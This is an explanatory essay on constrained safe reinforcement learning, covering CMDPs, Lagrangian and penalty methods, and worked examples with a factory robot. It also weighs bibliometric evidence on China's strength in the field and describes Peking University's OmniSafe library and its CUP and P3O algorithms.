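# Why Constrained Safe Reinforcement Learning Became a Strength of Chinese Academia

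## What is constrained reinforcement learning?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to do a task as well as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm under a fixed limit. It is a branch of safe reinforcement learning, which aims to prevent such machines from doing damage during or after training. Researchers at Chinese universities publish much of the work on it and maintain widely used software for it, although most of the founding methods came from elsewhere. Some explanations for China's strength in the field concern money and careers, while others concern features of the method, such as its closeness to control engineering or the ease of testing it in simulation.

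### Reward and cost

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, which is anything that observes a situation and acts in it. One example is a wheeled robot that carries parts across a factory floor. At every time step the robot is in some state (its position, its speed and whatever its sensors detect nearby) and takes an action, such as turning or speeding up. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, often with some randomness. In current work it is usually a neural network. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that might measure its progress towards the drop-off point. An episode is one run from start to finish. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

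Maximizing reward doesn't keep the robot out of the lane where people walk if that lane is the quickest way across. The obvious fix, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters the lane, works badly. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) explains that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to use the lane anyway, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a careful robot doesn't address the times it entered the lane while learning.

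Constrained reinforcement learning (RL) measures harm separately from reward. Each step has both a reward and a cost, for instance 1 if the robot is in a lane it should avoid and 0 if it is not. The designer sets a limit on the average total cost, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates how this differs from a fixed penalty with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

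### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of an RL problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions $c(s,a)$, each with its own limit $d$. With a single cost, the problem that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out is

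$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy might produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues left out the discounting, gave a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe contact, ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set $d$ to 25. A policy therefore met the constraint if, on average, at most 2.5% of its steps were unsafe.

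According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui), one reason to choose this formulation is that cost adds up over time exactly as reward does, so existing theory and algorithms for reward carry over.

A small problem with known transition probabilities requires no learning. Let $x(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program, which standard software can solve. A robot on a factory floor has too many states to list and unknown transition probabilities, so researchers mostly use learning methods that add a penalty for cost.

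### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method attaches a price $\lambda$, never negative, to each unit of cost and folds the limit into a single score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

For any given price this is an ordinary RL problem. The limit $d$ is a constant, so the policy with the best score is simply the one that does best when each step pays $r-\lambda c$. Training alternates between the policy and the price:

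1. Run the current policy for some episodes and record its average total cost.
2. Improve the policy by ordinary RL, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward.
3. Update the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
4. Go back to the first step.

When the average cost is over the limit, the bracket in step 3 is positive and the price rises, so the next round of training weighs harm more heavily. When the cost is under the limit, the price falls, possibly to zero, so the robot does not stay more cautious than the limit requires.

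Suppose the robot has only two policies. Policy A drives through the lane and earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40. Policy B goes around and earns 6 at a cost of 10. If the limit on average cost is 25, A exceeds it and B stays 15 below it. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss before each episode gives an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 25, exactly at the limit. Choosing A more often would exceed the limit, and choosing it less often would lower the reward, so 8 is the highest average reward possible within the limit.

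The matching price is the one at which A and B score the same. Setting $10-40\lambda=6-10\lambda$ gives $\lambda=4/30$, or about 0.13.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus priced cost, at 0.10 | at 4/30 | at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 6.0 | 4.67 | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 4.67 | 4.0 |
| Half A, half B | 8 | 25 | 5.5 | 4.67 | 3.0 |

When the Lagrange multiplier is 0.10, policy A has the higher penalized reward, but its cost of 40 exceeds the limit of 25, so the multiplier rises. At 0.20, policy B has the higher penalized reward and its cost is well under the limit, so the multiplier falls. The two policies tie at 4/30, which is also the rate at which the best attainable reward increases with the limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 therefore increases that reward by about 0.13.

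Other constrained problems can also need a mixture. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, published in *Operations Research* in 1989, shows that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, and finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. So with one limit, the robot needs to toss its coin in at most one state.

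The same two policies show a practical problem with the method. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, with $\alpha=0.002$. Policy A's cost is 15 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.03 a round and reaches 0.15 after five rounds. Policy B then scores better, and because its cost is 15 under the limit, the multiplier falls to 0.12. That makes A score better again, and the two policies keep alternating. Over many rounds the cost averages 25, which is the limit, but every other round exceeds it by 15.

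A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the swings persist. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding a learned multiplier to a standard algorithm takes relatively little code, but warns that training can oscillate. To address this, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) adapted the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. Their multiplier responds to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach by treating the whole training process as a feedback loop, and shows that both the classic update and the 2020 one are special cases of its controller.

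Even the basic Lagrangian method holds costs down, but it also reduces performance. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with and without a Lagrangian penalty on 18 simulated robot tasks. With the penalty, PPO's average overshoot of the cost limit was less than 3% of its overshoot without the penalty, but its average reward was only about a quarter as large.

### What an average limit lets through

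Now suppose that hitting a person has a cost of 2,000, and that the robot hits someone in one of 100 episodes and incurs no cost in the other 99. The average cost is 20, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25. It would still satisfy that limit if the robot hit someone once every 80 episodes, as long as the other episodes had zero cost.

This is the best-known weakness of the standard formulation, and researchers outside China have criticized it as strongly as anyone. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) of the University of Freiburg objected that an expected total does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and proposed tracking how long unsafe stretches last. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst episodes. For the 100 episodes above, the worst ten average 200,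 eight times the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies this worst-tenth measure to policies produced by standard algorithms, and its results suggest that changing the measure is not enough. In the navigation tasks it covers, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring the worst tenth under control.

A designer can also set stricter limits, such as capping the CVaR, capping the probability of an accident, requiring the total to stay under the limit with probability one, or imposing a state-wise constraint, which must hold in every state the robot visits. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven such formulations and note that a guarantee that holds with probability one gives more safety than an average does, but usually less reward. Still, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most CMDP methods limit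 cost summed over a run and only a few consider the immediate cost.

A designer can fix part of this problem through the choice of cost, without leaving the CMDP. Suppose entering a failure state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else incurs a cost. The expected undiscounted total is then the probability of failure, and a limit of 0.001 allows an average of at most one failure per thousand episodes. But no choice of cost changes the order of events in training. The Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier in response to costs the robot has already incurred, so a robot that learns on a real floor may have to cause harm before the algorithm can discourage it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) similarly criticizes constrained criteria for not preventing fatal consequences in the short term, and adds that the right threshold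 is hard to choose.

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their users intend, raise a deeper objection. They argue that constrained RL only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Ray and colleagues answered that people can teach a cost function by example or by stating preferences, as they already do with rewards. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would transfer from one task to the next better than a reward for assembling one particular widget. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

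### The other branches of safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández divided safe RL into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Constrained RL is in the first group and is easy to confuse with related methods.

- Risk-sensitive objectives fold danger into the quantity the agent maximises, for example by subtracting a multiple of the variance of its total reward, and set no separate limit.
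- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome may be.
- Shielding puts a separate component between policy and machine, which checks each action against a formal rule ("always avoid this region unless that door is open") and blocks or replaces the ones that break it.
- Human intervention gives that job to a person, who watches the agent learn and overrides its dangerous actions.

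The branches of safe RL overlap. A cap on CVaR, for example, puts a risk measure inside a constraint, and an engineer can add a shield to a policy trained with a Lagrangian method. The distinction between safe and constrained RL still matters when counting papers, because a count of constrained RL papers should not include all of these branches.

### Where the model came from

The CMDP predates concern about unsafe AI, and its early uses were in communication networks. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* credits Lazar, and Hsiao and Lazar, with using the model to maximize network throughput while keeping delays within bounds, and Nain and Ross with applying it to decisions about network access. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which presents a unified theory of the model. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as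 a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The book covers the Lagrangian approach and the linear program, and applies the model to a single-server queue.

For years afterwards, RL researchers made little use of it. In 2015 García and Fernández listed the constrained criterion as one of four ways to change the objective, and their overview of the field listed only three groups of authors under it. In 2017 an algorithm called constrained policy optimization applied the CMDP to neural-network policies. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration and called the CMDP framework its "de-facto standard". In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues listed 22 representative entries for the expected-cost formulation alone, all from 2017 to 2023.

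## Is it really a Chinese strength, and how can that be measured?

A country can be strong in constrained RL in at least five ways. Its researchers can publish many papers, write a disproportionate share of the papers that others cite, invent the methods, maintain widely used software, or get the methods working in real cars and factories. A country can be strong in one of these ways without being strong in the others. It could publish the most papers by testing small variations on an algorithm invented elsewhere, and a team of a dozen people could maintain the field's main software library while adding few papers to the national count.

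The evidence that China is strong in constrained safe reinforcement learning is best for software and mixed for invention. Evidence from papers and citations is indirect, because the published counts cover much wider fields than this one. There is almost no evidence from real systems.

### Counts of AI safety papers

The most detailed public counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that sorts research articles by topic and country. They cover AI safety as a whole, of which constrained RL is a small part. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. American organizations contributed to 30% of them and Chinese organizations, in second place, to 12%. Among the most-cited tenth of each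 year's articles, China was again second, with 18% to America's 44%.

These percentages cover a wide mix of research. ETO trained a machine learning model to find papers broadly related to AI safety, security and similar concerns, and warns that the model includes some false positives. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, listed data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness among the notable themes. A paper on keeping a simulated robot under a cost limit has little in common with these topics.

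The counts also leave out articles without an English title or abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool behind these figures, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. The number of missing articles could be large. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) found 4,365 China-affiliated articles on "machine learning" in Scopus, an international database, and 10,733 for the equivalent Chinese term in CNKI, a Chinese one. They cautiously took this to mean that the two literatures are roughly similar in size.

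It is less clear whether the missing papers matter for safety topics. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional groups of papers, although their data included CNKI at the time. They inferred that Chinese researchers either publish such work in English or cite enough English work that their papers fall into the same groups. The omission therefore probably lowers China's totals without hiding whole topics.

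The figures also need care because they change so much between editions. The American share of AI safety articles was 40% for 2017 to 2022, 30% for 2018 to 2023, and 21% for 2019 to 2024, the period that ETO's *AI safety* page now covers. Most of that fall can't be real. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, 30% of 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles, yet the newest edition has 11,829, even though ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, so revised data must explain much of the drop. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work. The Chinese share was 12% in all three editions, though China's share of the most-cited articles fell from 20% to 16%.

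### The specialisation index

Raw shares are a poor guide to a country's strength in one topic, because China publishes a great deal of AI research of every kind. A specialisation index corrects for this:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{country's share of papers on the topic}}{\text{country's share of papers in the wider field}}$$

An index of 1 means that a country publishes as much on the topic as its overall output would predict, and a higher index means that it publishes more.

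China's share of AI safety articles and its share of all AI articles have to come from the same source. ETO puts China's share of all AI articles at 25% for 2019 to 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts it at nearly 36% for 2025, using provisional data from a different database with a different counting rule. Dividing ETO's 12% for AI safety by Hung's 36% instead of ETO's 25% would make China look a third less specialised, only because the two shares came from different sources.

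The table uses only ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024. ETO uses "autonomy" for research on self-driving vehicles, multi-agent systems and related topics, and the figures in that row come from its page on the subject. The figures for the most-cited articles are also ETO's, and those for AI in medicine come from its announcement.

| Topic | China's share | US share | China's index | US index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
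| All AI | 25% | 14% | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| Autonomy | 19% | 18% | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| AI and medicine | 15% | 21% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| All AI, most cited | 33% | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety, most cited | 16% | 30% | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| Autonomy, most cited | 26% | 26% | 0.79 | 1.08 |

China's index for AI safety is about 0.5, whether one counts all articles or only the most cited. Because ETO rounds its shares, the true figure for all articles could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.51, which doesn't change the conclusion. Missing affiliations are a bigger concern, since ETO can't assign an article to a country without knowing where its authors work. Comparing China directly with the United States avoids most of this problem. In ETO's data, about 15 of every 1,000 AI articles with a Chinese affiliation are on AI safety, compared with about 45 of every 1,000 with an American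 affiliation.

So on the broad definition, China is underspecialised in AI safety, though some of its universities still rank very high. Tsinghua University has 588 AI safety articles in ETO's data, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646. Tsinghua also has the largest number of highly cited articles of any organization, but Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations each.

None of this rules out a Chinese strength in constrained RL, because a specialisation in such a small topic would not be visible in China's overall share. Suppose constrained RL makes up 2% of AI safety articles and Chinese groups write half of the constrained RL articles. Those articles would account for only one percentage point of China's 12% share, and its share of all other AI safety articles would be about 11%.

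### Whose paper is it?

All these figures depend on the rules for assigning papers to countries. ETO uses the affiliations listed in each article, so a Chinese citizen at the University of Texas counts for the United States. An article with authors in several countries counts once, in full, for each of them, so national shares can add up to more than 100%.

Hung uses fractional counting, which splits each paper among its authors. If four authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four sixths of a paper and the others get a sixth each. Under ETO's rule, each country would get one full paper. Even with fractional counting, it is still hard to assign credit for a professor who holds posts in two countries, and such appointments are common enough in Chinese AI research to affect the counts.

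How much credit China gets for the safe RL review by Gu and colleagues depends on the counting method. The team worked at institutions including the Technical University of Munich, Peking University, King's College London and Tongji University in Shanghai. ETO's rule counts the review once each for China, Germany and Britain. Splitting the credit equally among countries gives China a third, and counting by first author gives it all to Germany. Counting by nationality would require information that title pages don't carry, and guessing from surnames would count people born and trained in Singapore or California as Chinese.

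China's share of highly cited AI articles depends a good deal on how articles are credited to countries. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) credits China with 16% if any author's affiliation counts and 12% if only the first author's does. China has 11% of the articles from a single country and 27% of those written across borders. The United States leads on all four measures, with 45%, 35%, 41% and 53%. Because China's share is higher in cross-border work, counting any author's affiliation would probably overstate its contribution to constrained RL too, so a fair count would have to report results under more than one rule.

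### A lead from the Map of Science

Another ETO tool, the Map of Science, has a category closer to constrained RL. The Map groups papers into nearly 92,000 clusters based on citations between them and the similarity of their text. A commenter on an online newsletter reported filtering it for clusters in which at least 30% of papers concern AI safety. In eight of these clusters, more than 10% of the papers were Chinese, and one of the eight was on safe RL. Most of the others that the commenter described were about adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) or explainability. Eleven clusters were below 10%, including one on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

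The comment is a useful lead, but claims like it get repeated as proof, and 10% is a very low threshold. China has a quarter of all AI articles in ETO's data, so a cluster at 10% has an index of only 0.4. The comment doesn't give China's share of the safe RL cluster. It could be 11%, which is less than half of what China's overall AI output would predict, or it could be 60%.

The Map's method adds to the doubt. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an algorithm draws the clusters and that a subject expert might group the papers differently. The usual setting for AI safety includes clusters where at least 10% of papers are relevant. The reader's stricter 30% threshold would drop any cluster where safe RL is mixed into a larger body of robotics or control engineering, and those clusters might contain a lot of Chinese work. The Map also omits papers available only in China-based journals.

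The clusters also shift over time. When Toner and Acharya used the Map, the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a mixed cluster of writing about AI futures, alongside books by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. It was later in the safe RL cluster. The paper surveys several open problems, and safe exploration is only one of them, so the safe RL cluster probably covers more than constrained RL.

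Toner and Acharya included "safe exploration" in their search terms, but none of the eight clusters they ended up with was mainly about safe RL. They suspected that some research on reward learning had been grouped into clusters on ordinary deep RL, and the same may have happened to safe RL research. The United States led in all three areas they examined. China had grown fast in robustness, ranked third in reward learning and was far behind in interpretability.

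### Where ten methods came from

Counting new methods is harder than counting papers, because someone has to decide what counts as a method. The documentation of OmniSafe, Peking University's open-source library of safe RL algorithms, has a ready-made list, *On-Policy Algorithms*, which covers methods that learn only from episodes run with the current policy. Four of its fourteen entries are ordinary RL algorithms without constraints. The other ten are below, with the place where each lead group worked.

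| Method | Period | Lead group |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | to 2020 | University of California, Berkeley |
| Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) | to 2020 | Technion, Israel |
| Projection-based CPO (PCPO) | to 2020 | Princeton University |
| First-order constrained optimization (FOCOPS) | to 2020 | New York University, with a co-author at its Shanghai campus |
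| PID Lagrangian | to 2020 | University of California, Berkeley |
| Early terminated MDP | 2021–2022 | Chinese University of Hong Kong |
| Sauté RL | 2021–2022 | Huawei's research lab in Britain |
| Simmer | 2021–2022 | Huawei's research lab in Britain |
| Penalized PPO (P3O) | 2021–2022 | Tsinghua University |
| Constrained update projection (CUP) | 2021–2022 | Peking University |

Of the ten papers, four have lead groups in the United States, two in Britain, two in mainland China, and one each in Israel and Hong Kong. A generous count that credits China with Hong Kong, a Chinese company's foreign lab and a co-author in Shanghai would reach six. The tally is approximate because it leaves out most co-authors, but the gap between two and six comes almost entirely from the counting rule.

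Groups outside China led all five of the listed methods from 2020 or earlier, while all five of the later ones have some Chinese connection. Judging by this list, China joined the field after its main ideas were in place and then contributed quickly.

Two things weaken the list as evidence. Peking University's researchers chose what went on it, and CUP is partly the work of the same team, so researchers building a library in Berkeley might have chosen differently. Being on the list also doesn't mean a method performs well. In OmniSafe's own benchmarks, which set the cost limit at 25, CUP earned the highest reward of all the constrained methods in one hopping-robot task, but only slightly more than CPO. In a simple navigation task it earned 14.4, against 18.5 for TRPO, a 2015 algorithm, with a plain Lagrangian penalty. P3O earned 1.6 there and still exceeded the limit on average. The results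 vary so much from run to run that small differences mean little, but the newer methods are not far ahead of the older ones.

### Tools and real systems

The claim of Chinese strength is easiest to defend for shared software. In 2023 Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium replaced OpenAI's Safety Gym as a maintained set of tasks, and OmniSafe then supplied algorithms to run in it. OmniSafe's benchmark covers twenty algorithm variants on fourteen simulated tasks, includes the scripts to reproduce the results, and keeps the safety limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used at OpenAI. For a newcomer, most of the work of comparing a new method with older ones is therefore already done.

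That kind of strength belongs to one university. It would show up under any counting rule, but it could disappear if a few people changed jobs, and it is weak evidence of how many Chinese groups are good at constrained RL. A proper measure would be the fraction of new papers worldwide whose experiments use these tools. Nobody seems to have published that figure.

The publication record is close to useless for judging whether China leads in deploying constrained safe reinforcement learning on real systems. ETO points out that companies and militaries may never publish their research, and that paper counts alone can't show which country is ahead. Chinese companies do publish on AI safety: ETO lists 162 articles for Tencent, 125 for Alibaba and 76 for Baidu, compared with 326 for Microsoft. But these articles cover all of AI safety, and publishing research doesn't show that a company uses it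 in its products. Measuring deployment would require knowing which machines on the road or the factory floor run a policy trained under an explicit cost limit, and that information isn't public for any country.

### The count that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a count of constrained RL papers by country, though it would not be very hard to do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety and sorted them into 17 subdomains. Constrained RL is not one of the subdomains and there is no breakdown by country, but the code is public.

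An adapted version would search for constrained RL papers, including those with state-wise constraints, and a person would check a sample of the model's decisions. It would need to cover more than those three venues, because P3O appeared at IJCAI, a general AI conference, and robotics conferences, control journals and Chinese-language journals probably contain many more such papers. For each paper it would record every author's institution, then report totals by whole counting, fractional counting and first author.

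China's share of constrained RL papers would be better compared with its share of all RL papers from the same venues than with its share of all AI papers. The latter include work on image recognition and medical scans, where China may be strong or weak for unrelated reasons. If Chinese institutions wrote 45% of both constrained RL papers and all RL papers, the index (the first share divided by the second) would be 1, and there would be no special strength to explain. A full census would also be better than a sample. With 200 papers drawn at random, a Chinese share of 45% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from 40%.

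### Three questions for any explanation

Until somebody does that count, the safest reading of "China is strong in constrained RL" is that Chinese researchers have built shared tools and have produced a burst of methods since 2021.

Rapid growth alone doesn't single China out, because many countries have expanded AI research. In ETO's data, Chinese output on AI safety grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while India's grew by 1,481% from a much smaller base. A good explanation of China's strength names something Chinese institutions had that others lacked or had less of.

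More money and more researchers would produce more papers on every topic, so they can explain a large number of Chinese papers on constrained RL but not an index above 1. The index for AI safety as a whole makes the focus on constrained RL even harder to explain, because Chinese researchers would have had to choose it while publishing comparatively little on the rest of the field.

The mainland Chinese methods on OmniSafe's list date from 2022, although Altman's book came out in 1999 and CPO in 2017. A cause that had been in place for decades can't explain that timing unless something else changed shortly before.

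## What have Chinese research groups contributed?

The burst of Chinese methods that began around 2021 came from a small group of researchers, a few of whom appear on paper after paper. The group centres on Peking University and also includes people from Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Beihang universities and the research labs of the online retailer JD.com. Most of their algorithms modify a method already published abroad so that it needs less computation or is easier to tune. Their software and their use of constrained reinforcement learning to train chatbots have probably mattered more.

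### Improve the policy, then repair it

Two of the best-known Chinese algorithms build on constrained policy optimization (CPO), the 2017 method from Berkeley. CPO uses episodes from its current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate how a changed policy would perform. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more total reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$, and the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. To predict how a new policy would change total reward and cost, CPO averages these advantages over the actions that policy would choose. The prediction is good only while the new policy behaves much like the old one, so CPO changes the policy in small steps.

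At each step CPO looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that stay close to $\pi_k$ and keep the predicted cost within the limit. To solve that problem for a neural network, it replaces the true functions with simple approximations, and the solution involves the inverse of a matrix with a row for every parameter in the network. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, wanted to avoid both the approximations and the matrix. Their algorithm, CUP, splits the step in two. First it improves the policy and ignores the limit:

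$$\pi_{k+\frac12}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\,A_r(s,a)\Big]-\alpha_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\big]}\Big\}$$

The ratio reweights each recorded action by how much more or less often the new policy would choose it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two policies act in the same state, and $\alpha_k$ is the charge for straying from the current one. The second step projects the result back towards the limit:

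$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi} D\big(\pi,\pi_{k+\frac12}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]+\beta_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\big]}\le d$$

$D$ is a distance between policies, which in practice is again the KL divergence. The left side of the constraint sums the current policy's measured cost, the predicted change, and a margin that grows as the new policy moves away from $\pi_k$ and the prediction becomes less reliable. The constant $\tilde\gamma$ is a reduced discount factor that matches the way CUP estimates advantages.

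The robot in the earlier example can drive through the lane, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, or go around it, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 10, with a cost limit of 25. If it now uses the lane in 40% of episodes, its average reward is 7.6 and its average cost is 22. The improvement step might raise lane use to 70%, where the reward is 8.8 and the cost is 31. The projection step then finds the most similar policy within the cost limit, which uses the lane in 50% of episodes, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 25. With the margin included, lane use would be slightly below 50%.

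CUP solves the second step with a multiplier that it updates by the same rule as the basic Lagrangian method, but it weighs excess cost against distance from the improved policy instead of against reward.

Yang and colleagues describe CUP as having a "rigorous safety guarantee". They prove that the cost of the repaired policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\iota\,\beta_k\sqrt{2\chi_k}}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\epsilon_c$$

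where $\chi_k$ is the size of the first step's change and $\epsilon_c$ is a worst-case one-step error in the cost estimate. The trouble is $\iota$, which grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many, so for the robots in the experiments the bound puts no figure on the possible overshoot. The case for CUP therefore rests on how it performed.

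In the paper that introduced CUP, Yang and colleagues ran six methods ten times each on five simulated robots, with a different cost limit for each. Only CUP kept its average cost within the limit on all five, and on each task it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit. Some of the margins were small, such as 769 ± 64 for CUP on the circling humanoid against 713 for FOCOPS, a 2020 method from New York University. CUP did less well in a later test by some of the same researchers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the algorithms on 20 navigation tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and CUP exceeded the limit on nine of them, CPO on twelve, and PPO with a plain Lagrangian penalty on only six.

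CUP refines earlier methods. Princeton's projection-based CPO had already improved the policy first and projected it back second, and FOCOPS had already done without CPO's approximations. An earlier version of the work, *CUP* (2022), compares CPO and both of these methods with the new algorithm in a table. CUP adds a theory for generalized advantage estimation, which averages estimates over several time steps to make them less noisy. Others had used this technique in safe RL without analysing it. Zhejiang deserves as much credit for CUP as Peking, since the first author gives a Peking address but the corresponding author and the second and third authors were at Zhejiang.

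### A penalty that switches off

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the constraint altogether. Their algorithm, P3O, maximizes a single expression:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A_r(s,a)\Big]-\kappa\,\max\Big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A_c(s,a)\Big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big\}$$

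The second term inside the braces is the predicted amount by which the new policy's cost exceeds the limit, scaled by $1-\gamma$. If the predicted cost is under the limit, the maximum is zero and P3O updates the policy exactly as PPO would. If it is over, the penalty is $\kappa$ times this term. P3O also uses PPO's clipping, which keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ so that the policy gains nothing by changing an action's probability greatly in one step. It takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped estimates for reward and the higher for cost.

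P3O penalizes only cost above the limit, so it differs from a fixed fine. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the robot uses the lane. Its average reward is $6+4p$ and its average cost is $10+30p$, which reaches the limit of 25 at $p=0.5$. As $p$ increases beyond one half, reward rises at a rate of 4 and the penalty at a rate of $30\kappa$, so any $\kappa$ above $4/30$ makes $p=0.5$ the best choice.

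That threshold, $4/30$, is the multiplier that the Lagrangian method has to find by trial and error, whereas P3O only needs a penalty above it. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a finite penalty at least as large as the largest multiplier gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. Strictly, the penalty has to be larger, because at exactly $4/30$ every value of $p$ from 0.5 to 1 gives the same score, and all but one of those values break the limit.

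Nobody knows the threshold in advance, and setting $\kappa$ very high is not a reliable solution. Zhang and colleagues show that the error from judging a new policy on old episodes can grow in proportion to $\kappa$. They rescale the advantages so that their size no longer depends on the task, and one fixed $\kappa$ then worked across the tasks they tried.

They first tested P3O over five runs on two tasks, each with a single cost limit. In one, a four-legged robot is rewarded for moving in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe zone, with a cost limit of 50. P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, and FOCOPS earned 232 at a cost of 35, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. CPO earned 214 and exceeded the limit. In the other, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs. P3O had a clearer lead there, with a reward of 4.57 against 3.49 for the next best method, although its average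 cost of 0.51 was just over the limit of 0.5. They then gave a navigating robot separate limits for two kinds of obstacle. Versions of P3O with only one limit ignored the other, and the full version met both. In the last test, several agents sharing a space kept their collisions under a limit while each headed for its own destination.

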